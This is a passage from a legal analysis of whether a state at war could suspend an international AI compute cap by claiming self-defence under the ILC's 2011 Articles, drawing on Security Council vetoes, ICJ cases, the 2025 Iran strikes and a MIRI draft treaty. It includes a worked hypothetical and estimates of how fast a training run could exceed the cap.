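Vetoes have stopped several attempts to make a formal finding. In April 1981 the United States, France and the United Kingdom vetoed a draft that would have declared South Africa's occupation of Namibia an act of aggression. In January 1982 the United States vetoed a draft that would have declared the same of Israel's measures in the Golan Heights, which had received nine votes in favour and five abstentions. A Syrian proposal against Israel after a raid in December 1955 never reached a vote. France's delegate said that the raid fell outside Chapter VII only because it had lasted no more than a few hours.

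Russia's invasion of Ukraine was harder for the system to handle because the accused state had a veto. Russia's *Letter dated 24 February 2022* informed the UN of measures taken in self-defence under Article 51 and enclosed President Vladimir Putin's speech of that morning. On 25 February the Council voted on a draft deploring Russia's aggression. Eleven members voted for it and three (China, India and the United Arab Emirates) abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

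Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania argued in their *Statement by the Republic of Lithuania on behalf of the Baltic States* (2022) that Article 27(3) of the Charter required Russia to abstain from voting on this draft. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and a related provision on regional bodies. A determination of aggression falls under Chapter VII. Even if the Baltic states were right about this draft, their argument would not prevent a permanent member from vetoing the determination that Article 15 requires.

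Pezzano, by contrast, argues that the Council has a duty to determine aggression when it occurs. Under Article 39, the Council "shall determine" the existence of such an act, the members gave it primary responsibility for peace, and the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. The traditional view is that Article 39 leaves the decision to the Council's judgment. In a 1992 dissent at the ICJ, Judge Christopher Weeramantry called the decision "entirely within the discretion of the Council". Pezzano reasonably points out that wide discretion still has limits. But a duty would make little difference to a treaty dispute, because nobody can enforce it against a permanent member.

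The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, answered Russia's claim within a week. It met in its first emergency session since 1997 and on 2 March adopted *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022) by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The resolution deplored Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms" and demanded a complete withdrawal. WSVN's *UN Assembly votes to demand that Russia stop war in Ukraine* notes that such resolutions are not legally binding but carry weight as a measure of international opinion.

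According to the commentary, the Assembly's vote would not be enough for Article 15, because only the Council's determination ends the limbo. But the article applies to a state "committing aggression" and does not mention a finding by anyone. A tribunal could treat the Assembly's vote as strong evidence, weigh it with the facts of the invasion, and apply the prohibition without waiting for the Council. This would be more sensible when only the aggressor's own veto prevents a Council finding. However, it would depart from what the ILC and Caflisch wrote, and an Assembly majority will not always be so large or so clearly right.

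The problem is worse for a limit on AI development than for most treaties. A useful compute cap would have to include the United States and China, and both have vetoes in the Security Council. Either could block a resolution that named it or an ally as the aggressor.

### How often states claim self-defence

States claim self-defence far more often than anyone rules on the claims. Sievers and Daws (2021), in *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51*, counted 16 cases in which states reported to the Security Council in the 40 years before the *Nicaragua* judgment, and 79 in the 33 years after it. They suggest that the judgment may be one cause of the increase, since governments learned from it that failing to report could count against them.

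Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) give a larger figure in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, which describes a catalogue of more than 400 communications to the Council between 1945 and 2018. Most of the gap probably comes from how communications were counted. Sievers and Daws treat a series of letters about the 1982 Falklands war as one case for each side, although Argentina sent 28 letters and the United Kingdom 20.

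Mexico has counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025, according to *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), an article in Just Security by the think tank Security Council Report. This suggests the practice is still growing, though an "invocation" may be a looser category than a report.

The Falklands letters show that rival claims of self-defence are not new. The Council responded to that war by finding a breach of the peace and demanding that Argentina withdraw, but it did not name an aggressor. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia each told the Council that it was defending itself in clashes along their border, though only Thailand cited Article 51. India did not formally write to the Council about its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, although it publicly used the language of self-defence.

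A report does not automatically lead to a meeting. Members' legal advisers usually discuss it informally, and if the Council does take up the conflict, the legal claim tends to get lost in a broader political debate. Other governments may not see the report, because the UN does not routinely alert them to it, so Lewis and colleagues warn against treating their silence as agreement. They found in *Quantum of Silence* (2019) that most uses of force, and most legal claims about them, draw no public response. A state that suspends an AI limit and claims self-defence should therefore expect most of the world not to respond, and that silence would not make its claim valid.

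### How long courts take

A court can decide a claim of self-defence without waiting for the Security Council. The ICJ did so in two of the cases below, and in the third, *Oil Platforms*, it used the law of self-defence to interpret a treaty.

| Case | Application filed | Judgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicaragua v. United States* | 9 April 1984 | 27 June 1986 | 2 years, 2 months |
| *Oil Platforms* (Iran v. United States) | 2 November 1992 | 6 November 2003 | 11 years |
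| *Armed Activities* (Congo v. Uganda) | 23 June 1999 | 19 December 2005 | 6 years, 6 months |

These times are counted from the application, and the fighting started earlier. The American attacks in *Oil Platforms* took place in 1987 and 1988, and the ICJ ruled on them about fifteen years later. Uganda had withdrawn its troops from the Congo by the time it lost the case, and the court did not set the compensation until 2022. Training a model takes months, so even the fastest of the three judgments would come too late to prevent a state from doing it.

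The ICJ can issue interim orders much sooner. It made one in *Nicaragua* about a month after the application, telling the United States to stop blocking or mining Nicaraguan ports. Such an order could in principle require both states to keep to a compute cap until judgment. It would not decide which of them was the defender, and a government at war might ignore it.

The ICJ can also hear a case only if both states consent. Of the Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom still accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so a case against any of the others usually needs a treaty clause that sends disputes to the court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance while the *Nicaragua* case was under way.

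A state that wins at the ICJ still may not secure compliance. The Charter lets it ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member can veto enforcement. Nicaragua went to the Council after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed draft resolutions calling for compliance in July and October 1986. INSDIP's table *Ejercicio del veto en el Consejo de Seguridad de las Naciones Unidas* lists both vetoes.

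A court may also reject a state's claim of self-defence without finding that the state committed aggression. The Congo asked the ICJ to find that Uganda had committed aggression. The ICJ rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence and held that Uganda had violated the ban on force, but did not call its conduct aggression. Under the 2011 Articles, such a ruling would defeat a suspension under Article 14. It would not necessarily trigger Article 15, so the losing state could still argue that it had validly suspended the treaty under the ordinary rules.

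### The strikes on Iran

The war over Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 combined rival claims of self-defence with a dispute about inspections, which makes it the closest recent parallel to a war between parties to an AI limit. Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars it from building nuclear weapons. It also has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that it is not diverting nuclear material. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of that agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

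Israel wrote to the Council on 17 June that it had acted "to thwart the threat of imminent Iranian attacks" and to protect its existence, but it did not cite Article 51. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. According to Just Security, the United States did cite Article 51, and described its strikes as necessary and proportionate to defend both Israel and itself after peaceful measures had run out. Iran claimed self-defence under the same article for its missile attacks on Israel and, on 23 June, on an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

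All three governments said they were defending themselves, and the disagreement was about law as well as fact. Many states accept self-defence only after an armed attack has occurred, a position that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, repeated in January 2024. On that view, Iran was the defender in June 2025 unless its earlier conduct already amounted to an armed attack. A smaller group, largely the United States and its allies, also accepts force against an imminent attack. On their view, whether Iran was the defender depends on what it was about to do, and the evidence for that is mostly secret. Several leading scholars, including some who take a broad view of self-defence, doubted that the strikes were lawful.

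The Council held emergency meetings but made no finding. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft calling for a ceasefire and never brought it to a vote. The United States could have vetoed any text that named it or Israel as an aggressor.

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. The law relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state suspend a treaty after another party's material breach. It allowed cooperation to resume only when Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were safe and its claimed right to enrich uranium was secure.

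The breach argument is weak. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it could not have breached it. The United States is a party, but the NPT does not expressly ban attacks on nuclear sites. Iran's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, which did not attack Iran, though Iran accused it of bias and of preparing the ground for the strikes.

Article 14 would have suited Iran's complaint better, but it does not cover treaties between states and international organisations. The International Law Commission left these out of the 2011 Articles on the ground that such organisations rarely take part in wars. Article 14 could therefore apply to Iran's promise to the other NPT parties to accept safeguards, but only by analogy to its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The same problem would arise for AI if a compute cap relied on an international inspectorate and each state signed a separate agreement with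 it. A state at war might then have a right to suspend the cap but no clear right to keep the inspectors out.

Iran's law was not an Article 9 notice either, because enacting a domestic statute does not notify anyone. On the day the law took effect, the IAEA was still waiting for official information from Iran.

IAEA inspectors left Iran in early July and began to return in late August. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but later that month the UN sanctions that had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran provide information without delay about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities but none of the three that the United States had bombed.

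The board treated Iran's obligations as still in force and asked Iran to perform them, much as the parties to the mine ban did with Ukraine. It therefore did not need to decide which state was defending itself. This approach kept the legal position clear, but it did not get inspectors into the damaged sites.

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, the Security Council had still not said which side had been defending itself in the June 2025 war. Article 15 applies to a particular conflict, so a finding about the first war would not automatically cover the second. Iran could argue that the two wars were one continuing conflict, which Israel had started by striking first. Its opponents could answer that the ceasefire had ended the first war. The 2011 Articles contain no test for deciding between these arguments.

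## Which limits stand in the way of self-defence

Even if everyone agreed which state was the victim, Article 14 would let that state suspend a treaty only insofar as the treaty's operation is "incompatible" with self-defence, and the ILC did not define that word. Very few treaties stop an army from firing back. Like many others, a limit on AI development would probably only leave a country somewhat weaker than it could be.

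### Two readings of "incompatible"

On a narrow reading, a treaty is incompatible with self-defence if complying with it would block a particular defensive act that is necessary and proportionate. A treaty that keeps troops out of a border strip meets this condition once an invader crosses the strip. On a wide reading, the treaty only has to leave the defender weaker than it would otherwise be. Ukraine's complaint about the mine ban fits the wide reading better.

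The wide reading has no obvious stopping point. A fishing quota, for example, reduces the tax revenue that pays for artillery shells. If any loss of strength were enough, a defender could suspend almost every treaty that cost it money, and the words "insofar as" would have very little effect. The ICJ rejected a similarly wide reading in *Nicaragua*, where a treaty clause allowed measures "necessary" to protect a state's essential security interests. It held that a measure did not qualify merely because it tended to protect those interests.

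The wide reading still has some merit. Article 14 is meant to protect the victim's full right to defend itself, and a state that has to fight with inferior weapons has arguably lost part of that right. Advantages in war also accumulate, and no government can prove in advance that a particular factory or AI model will stop a particular attack.

Older court decisions differ on how easily war can suspend a treaty. In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), the US Supreme Court asked whether a treaty provision on inheritance was "incompatible with national policy in time of war". This is a loose test, though the Court found the provision compatible. France's highest court held in 1953 that equal treatment for Italian farm tenants was incompatible with a state of war, although such treatment seems unlikely to have blocked any defensive act. A Dutch court was stricter in 1948. It thought that war could suspend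 a convention on marriage only to the extent that the convention's provisions had become "untenable". All three courts were asking about compatibility with war in general. Self-defence is narrower, since it covers only necessary and proportionate force, so the looser decisions give weak support to a wide reading of Article 14.

A tribunal would probably settle somewhere between the two readings. It could ask the defender what military use it has in mind, why it cannot meet that need within the treaty's limits, and whether the result would come in time to affect the war. A state would have a reasonable case if it wanted a larger model to spot incoming missiles in radar data and could show that its existing models miss them, but not if it wanted one because better AI is generally useful.

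### Does self-defence excuse training a model?

Suspending a compute cap ordinarily frees the aggressor from it too, so a defender might prefer to rely on Article 21 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which leaves the aggressor bound. But the international lawyer Federica Paddeu, in *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, gives an account of Article 21 under which it would hardly ever cover AI training.

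Paddeu separates two functions of self-defence. First, it is an exception to the ban on force, so a state that lawfully defends itself does not break the ban. Second, under Article 21, it excuses "collateral breaches" of other rules. For example, a state that bombs an invader's supply port also enters the invader's airspace and may disrupt trade that a commercial treaty protects.

Such a rule was unnecessary when a state of war displaced the ordinary law between enemies. Today that law continues during the fighting, and the states involved remain, in the ILC's phrase, formally at peace. The ILC's first version of the article, adopted in 1980, dealt only with the ban on force. James Crawford, the ILC's last Special Rapporteur on state responsibility, gave the article its present purpose in 1999. By then *Nicaragua* had shown that mining a port could breach a trade treaty as well as the ban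 on force.

On Paddeu's view, Article 21 therefore covers only breaches that result from defensive force. Embargoes, import bans and security barriers may help a state to defend itself, but they are not uses of force, so neither the ban on force nor its exception applies to them. Training a model is not a use of force either, even if the army later uses the model to choose targets. The state breaches the cap when it trains the model, before anyone fires a weapon.

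Article 21 would excuse some breaches of an AI treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far better than humans at every mental task. The treaty bars parties from destroying AI chips without supervision. A defender that bombed the invader's data centre would break this rule, but Article 21 would excuse the breach if the bombing was lawful. The defender still could not train a larger model on its own chips.

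A harder case is an army that retrains its drones every night on the day's footage. Its government could argue that the retraining is part of the fighting. That argument probably fails on Paddeu's account, because the retraining prepares for the attacks and is not a side effect of them.

State practice gives this account some support. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the United Kingdom invoked self-defence for its military response but not for its ban on Argentine imports. It and other governments sought to justify their import bans under a security exception in the world trade rules. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ considered whether self-defence could excuse the mining of ports, but tested the American trade embargo only against the security clause in the two countries' trade treaty. In 2004 Judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote that the right of self-defence did not extend to non-forcible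 measures such as Israel's barrier in occupied Palestinian territory.

Christakis and Bannelier argue the opposite, that Article 21's only useful role is to excuse non-forcible measures. The British example is the best evidence against them. West Germany and New Zealand also suspended air agreements with Argentina without pleading self-defence, but they had little reason to plead it because Argentina had not attacked them. Britain had strong reason to plead it, but did so only for its military action.

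Article 14 covers more than the side effects of force. Although its standing as customary law is doubtful, Paddeu names it as an option for defenders whose non-forcible measures infringe an aggressor's rights. A defender that wants to exceed the cap could therefore try to rely on Article 14 to cover its training, but this would probably release its enemy from the cap as well. Article 21 would keep the enemy bound, but it does not cover training.

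Paddeu's other route is countermeasures, under which the victim would stop observing the cap towards the aggressor until the aggression ended. This might work for a cap with two parties, although a state should choose countermeasures that let it resume compliance later, and it is unlikely to delete a useful model afterwards. It works badly for a cap with many parties. A state can close its market to one country only, but it cannot exceed a compute cap towards one country only, and countermeasures may not infringe the rights of third states. The ILC left open whether Article 21 excuses breaches of those rights.

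### How the ICJ handled self-defence in Oil Platforms

*Oil Platforms* shows how a court may treat a plea of self-defence in a dispute about a treaty on another subject. Iran sued over American attacks on its offshore platforms under a 1955 treaty of amity that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries' territories. The United States argued at first that the treaty did not apply to military action. In 1996 the ICJ disagreed, holding that a state can violate a treaty by force just as it can by an administrative decision.

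The United States then argued that the treaty did not prevent measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests, and that Article 21 would excuse any breach because the attacks were self-defence. At the hearings it argued instead that the treaty's security clause displaced the general law, including Article 21. Iran denied that the United States had been defending itself, but accepted that self-defence would have been a complete excuse.

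The ICJ interpreted the security clause in the light of the law on the use of force, without taking up Article 21. On its reading, an armed attack could be "necessary" under the clause only if it was also lawful self-defence. The American attacks failed that test, but Iran's claim also failed because the attacks had not interfered with commerce between the two countries.

Several judges objected that the court had brought the whole law on the use of force into a case about a commercial treaty, even though the treaty gave it power to decide only disputes about that treaty. Paddeu thinks the court could have avoided this by treating self-defence as an excuse for the alleged breach. Courts routinely apply the law of responsibility when they decide whether a state must answer for breaking a treaty.

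*Oil Platforms* matters most for an AI treaty that has its own security clause. A court that followed the judgment would not let a government decide for itself what its security required. If the government claimed self-defence, the court would ask whether the training was necessary and proportionate, which is close to the narrow reading of Article 14. Peaceful measures are also subject to such a test. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found the American embargo unnecessary under a similar clause.

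### Limits meant to hold even in self-defence

Some obligations, which international lawyers call obligations of "total restraint", bind a state acting in self-defence however much they hinder it. The phrase comes from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court held that environmental treaties were not meant to deprive a state of self-defence, but that a state must weigh environmental damage when deciding what force is necessary and proportionate.

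Crawford described obligations of total restraint as those that states express or intend as "a definitive constraint even to States in armed conflict". Humanitarian law and certain human rights qualify, but freedom of commerce does not, as even Iran accepted in *Oil Platforms*. Crawford wanted Article 21 itself to exclude these obligations from the self-defence justification, but the ILC preferred to put the exclusion in the commentary. The ILC's commentary on Article 14 has much the same effect, since under it a defender cannot override provisions designed for armed conflict. An AI limit that counted as total restraint would therefore bind the defender under both Article 14 and Article 21, whatever "incompatible" means.

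The MIRI draft gives such an argument some support. Its preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", and Article I forbids developing it "by any means". It would be strange if a rule against human extinction were intended to lapse when one state invades another. But "by any means" is about methods, so it is weaker than the mine ban's "never under any circumstances", and the articles that set out the draft's limits on training, chips and research do not mention war.

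The argument is also stronger for the ban on superintelligence than for the compute cap that supports it. Scher and colleagues set the cap low as a precaution, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more computation than the cap would allow. A defender that trained another model of that size could say it was recreating a risk that already exists. But Article II of the draft requires parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the defender would have to argue against a presumption it had accepted by signing.

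Deliberately building a superintelligence would be very hard to justify as self-defence, even without the idea of total restraint. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article 14 protects only self-defence that accords with the Charter, and it is hard to imagine such a system being a proportionate response to any invasion. In practice, though, a government would deny that its new model was a superintelligence.

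### What the proposed limits would require

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the first limit. Runs below these limits would need approval only if they exceeded 10²² FLOP.

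Other proposals set the cap at different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists caps of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil proposed the lowest in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), drawing on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The campaign group PauseAI proposed the highest, which is ten thousand times larger.

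A lower cap would make it easier for a defender to satisfy Article 14. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, they would reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP could catch fairly small, specialised military systems, so a defender could more easily point to something it needed but could not build under the cap. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would let it build much more, which would weaken its case for exceeding the limit.

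By the same estimate, a state's data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at the same efficiency, would pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Training the most powerful models takes far more computation, but the state would breach the cap before the other parties had time to object.

The MIRI draft supports the cap with several other obligations:

- **Reporting and approval.** Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a state must hand over the training code, give access to the data and estimate the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.
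- **Chip registration.** States must keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities. They must register the chips' locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips normally requires 14 days' notice and approval, though there is an exception for emergencies.
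- **Inspection.** States must accept continuous checks at these facilities, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices for switching chips off remotely. Sensitive sites can have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners.
- **Research ban.** States must prevent prohibited research into better general training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications remains legal.

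Two proposals from November 2026 would not create obligations between states, so Article 14 could not apply to them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require outside testing of powerful models and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A government at war could amend its own legislation or release its companies from their agreement. It would need Article 14 only if it had also promised other states to keep the limits in place.

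The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids the conflict differently, by excluding national defence from its scope. A compute cap with the same exclusion would rarely obstruct a state's defence, because the army could train systems of any size. But the cap would also fail to restrain the organisations most likely to want a dangerous system during a war.

### The obligations under each reading

The table applies the two readings to the obligations in the MIRI draft, assuming the enemy is one of the states whose inspectors enforce it. No tribunal has ruled on anything similar, so the entries are predictions.

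| Obligation | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Continues, unless the defender needs a specific system and cannot make do with existing or smaller models | Defender may suspend it |
| Research ban | Almost always continues, since research is slow and work on specific applications is allowed | Defender may suspend it |
| Chip registration | Defender may withhold locations from the enemy, but could still declare how many chips it has | Defender may suspend it, since even totals reveal its strength |
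| Reporting and approval | Defender may suspend it for military runs, and may ignore the enemy's veto | Defender may suspend it, except perhaps for civilian runs with no military value |
| On-site inspection | Defender may exclude enemy inspectors, but could still accept neutral ones or cameras | Defender may suspend it wherever it reveals anything useful |

The wide reading leaves the defender bound by hardly any of the treaty. The narrow reading has a stranger result, because it tends to preserve the limits and remove the checks. Scher and colleagues describe concentrated chips as easier to "surveil and disable", which they count as an advantage because it would help other states to stop a violator. A country under attack would have good reason to stop updating the register of data centres, since the enemy could use it to choose targets. The approval rule is even easier to challenge, since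 it would let an enemy official forbid a training run that the cap allows.

The cap is harder to challenge on the narrow reading because it leaves the defender substantial options. The MIRI draft allows states to keep running existing models on monitored chips, including models larger than the cap would let them train. Its technical body can also authorise exceptions for particular activities it considers safe, although the United States and China could each veto them. A defender would have to show that neither the existing models nor the available exceptions were adequate for its defence.

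Whether the research ban stands in the way of self-defence could depend on how long the war lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued, after two years of unrestricted research a training run at the cap could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. A government in a long war might therefore want to suspend the research ban and keep the cap. It could call this the smaller breach, but its treaty partners would disagree, because a discovery is easier to copy than a data centre and inspectors cannot make researchers forget it.

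Removing inspectors could also trigger Article VII of the MIRI draft, which requires owners to switch off their chips if the available checks cannot show that they are free of prohibited uses. A defender that expelled enemy inspectors for good military reasons might then have to shut down the data centres that run its air defence software. Even on the narrow reading, it could suspend the shutdown rule for those data centres. It would then be running large numbers of unchecked chips, and other states would have only its promise that it was respecting the cap.

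Neutral inspectors could reduce the problem, and the draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites show that inspection can be limited. If a neutral team could visit without telling the enemy where the chips were, a tribunal should find it hard to accept that inspection itself was incompatible with self-defence. The defender would still have to trust the team to keep the location secret.

### Which category could an AI treaty claim?

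The annex to the 2011 Articles matters here because the ILC made the defender's right to suspend a treaty subject to Article 7. None of the annex's twelve categories is arms control or disarmament, but if an AI treaty fell within one of them, the other parties could argue that it continued in wartime, and they could use that argument against the defender as well as the attacker. The argument would not be conclusive, because the ILC describes the categories as presumptions that states can rebut, and sometimes only part of a treaty falls within them.

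The category of "multilateral law-making treaties" sounds like the most promising alternative. The commentary borrows its definition from the British jurist Arnold McNair: treaties that make rules for the parties' future conduct "without creating an international regime, status, or system". A compute cap with an inspectorate, a chip register and a governing council creates such a system. A short treaty in which a hundred states renounced superintelligence, with no bodies or procedures to implement it, would fit the definition better but be much harder to enforce.

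The government statements behind this category also give little support to the idea that a limit on AI would survive war. In 1948 the United States and Britain both took the view that such treaties survive war, but they were writing about "non-political" treaties, and Britain's examples were conventions on air navigation, post and telegraphs. A limit that rival powers negotiate to restrain each other is highly political. Both governments also thought that war could suspend even non-political treaties between enemies.

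The category of permanent regimes includes some political treaties. McNair observed that the treaties neutralising Switzerland and Belgium were political but survived war because their object was to create a permanent system. A treaty limiting AI might qualify if its parties meant it to last for ever. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, so it is not obviously permanent, even though it could last for decades.

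A government could also argue that a compute cap protects the environment, because an uncontrolled AI system might make the planet uninhabitable. This argument is strained, because the ILC had treaties about the natural environment in mind. It also acknowledged that states do not agree that all of those treaties apply in wartime. The category for the law of armed conflict would suit a rule on how armies may use AI in battle much better than a rule on how large a model anyone may train.

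Parts of an AI treaty have a stronger claim to continue during a war. The annex covers treaties that establish international organisations and treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The MIRI draft would create a technical body to coordinate inspections and provides for a dispute resolution process. Those provisions could continue, although the annex does not settle whether a warring state must keep taking part in an organisation's work. The technical body might therefore survive, while the general factors in Article 6 would determine whether the cap it was meant to enforce through inspections did too.

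Under Article 10, a state that validly suspended the cap would still be bound by any duty that applies independently of the treaty. For example, a state that suspended a chemical weapons treaty would still be bound by the customary ban on using such weapons. But no customary rule appears to limit how much computation a state may use to train an AI model, so suspending the cap would leave no limit in force.

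## How rival claims of self-defence could undo an AI limit: a worked case

The case in this section is invented. Ten states have a treaty that caps AI training runs at 10²⁴ operations, requires them to declare their large data centres and lets inspectors from the other parties visit. It has no provision about war. A and B are rivals, and C is on good terms with both. A and B each have 100,000 AI chips in declared data centres, where they run models that predate the treaty.

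### Six weeks of war

On day 1, one of B's patrol boats sinks near an island that both A and B claim, and within hours the two are firing missiles at each other. In fact, A's government ordered the attack on the boat without lawful reason, and B is defending itself. Outsiders cannot establish this, because the two governments publish contradictory radar tracks.

On day 2 both governments report to the Security Council that they are acting in self-defence. On day 3 both notify the other parties that they are suspending the cap and the inspections under Article 14, and both send the inspectors home. C objects to both notices on day 5. On day 9 a permanent member friendly to A vetoes a draft resolution naming A as the aggressor. The fighting stops on day 42.

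Someone who knew all the facts could apply the 2011 Articles without much trouble. A's notice fails because A is not defending itself, and Article 15 bars an aggressor from a suspension that benefits it. B's notice is partly valid. B writes that its existing models miss some of A's missiles in radar data and that it needs a larger model. That claim might well pass the incompatibility test for one training run, but it does not justify dropping the whole cap or expelling C's inspectors along with A's. C's objection to A's notice is therefore correct, but its objection to B's is only partly so.

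But C does not know all the facts. A's lawyers can send almost the same letter as B's, including the claim of missile detection, and C cannot tell which state is being honest. C objects to both letters, which leaves both questions open under Article 9 until the states settle them. The Council never makes a finding, so A and B each go on acting as though they were released from the treaty.

### Who classifies whom

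Together, Articles 14 and 15 in effect let a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty while the aggressor remains bound by it. The rule's effect on the cap depends on who applies it.

| Who decides which state is the defender | Cap on A | Cap on B |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted decision-maker, which correctly names A as the aggressor | In force | Suspended as far as B's defence requires |
| A trusted decision-maker, which wrongly names B as the aggressor | Suspended as far as A's supposed defence requires | In force |
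| Each state decides for itself | Suspended | Suspended |
| Each state decides for its enemy | In force | In force |

If each state decides for itself whether it is acting in self-defence, a self-serving letter from each is enough to produce the same result as the old doctrine that war annuls treaties, at least while the fighting lasts. The ILC rejected that doctrine in Article 3. Letting each state classify its enemy instead would save the cap, but it would bind B as tightly as A and so defeat the purpose of Article 14.

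Suppose instead that the treaty's parties trust some body to decide who the aggressor is, and that on day 4 it names A. A's notice then has no effect, and any training A does above the cap is a breach. C and the other parties know whom to put pressure on. B can train its missile detection model, but it has to let neutral inspectors back in and keep its other training within the cap.

This is a much better result, though it has limits. A may ignore the decision and keep its chips running. B still ends the war with a model above the cap, so the number of states lawfully exceeding it falls only from two to one. That might satisfy someone who wanted the treaty to stop one rival overtaking another, but someone who wanted it because any large training run might get out of control would have less reason to be satisfied.

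### How long a breach takes

The decision would also have to come quickly. The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips perform each second. Suppose each of A's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and spends 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Together they perform:

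100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap, takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, takes about 29 days.

The assumed speed is close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The estimate by Scher and colleagues gives a shorter time of about 3 hours for a run at the cap, which implies that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is plausible with faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the larger run would then take just under 12 days. Nvidia's later B200 is rated at a little over twice the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40 per cent use it would need about 3 hours and 13 days. The 7 hours and 29 days are therefore cautious estimates for a state with up-to-date chips.

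They cover only the time on the chips, however. Engineers also need data, tested code and electricity, and hardware failures interrupt large runs. If A could use only 10,000 chips, the runs would take almost three days and more than nine months respectively. A might also have to rewire its data centres first because, as Scher and colleagues point out, chips connected by slow cables can sometimes run existing models but not train new ones. But A chose when the war would start, and a government that expects a war can prepare for most of this in peacetime.

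The next table compares these speeds with legal deadlines. It assumes that all 100,000 chips run without interruption at the rate calculated above. The deadlines for inspection, explanation and withdrawal come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Procedure | Time | Computation possible in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours | 3 times the cap |
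| A state must explain a suspected breach | 5 days | 17 times the cap |
| The ICJ's interim order in *Nicaragua* | About a month | About 100 times the cap |
| Notice of withdrawal from the treaty | 12 months | About 1,300 times the cap |
| The ICJ's judgment in *Nicaragua* | 2 years, 2 months | About 2,800 times the cap |

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. Even so, B could finish several training runs at the cap before inspectors reached the building. The inspection also needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

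The deadlines are more useful against large runs. A begins its run of 10²⁶ operations on day 3 and finishes on day 32. A body that could decide within five days, and that A was willing to obey, could stop this run with more than four-fifths of the work left. It could not act in time to stop B's run, which may end before C has read the notice.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a compute cap, based on construction times. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement has acquired the chips and is just starting to build facilities for them, so the parties need enough warning to stay ahead. A and B, however, have already built their facilities. The treaty let them keep their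 chips running for permitted uses, and they can start a forbidden run on the same chips as soon as the inspectors leave.

A state also gives up less by suspending the treaty than by withdrawing from it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that withdraws must cooperate during the notice period in removing its large groups of chips or making them permanently unusable. If it instead suspends the treaty under Article 14, it keeps its chips and tells its partners that it intends to return.

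### What happens to the states outside the war

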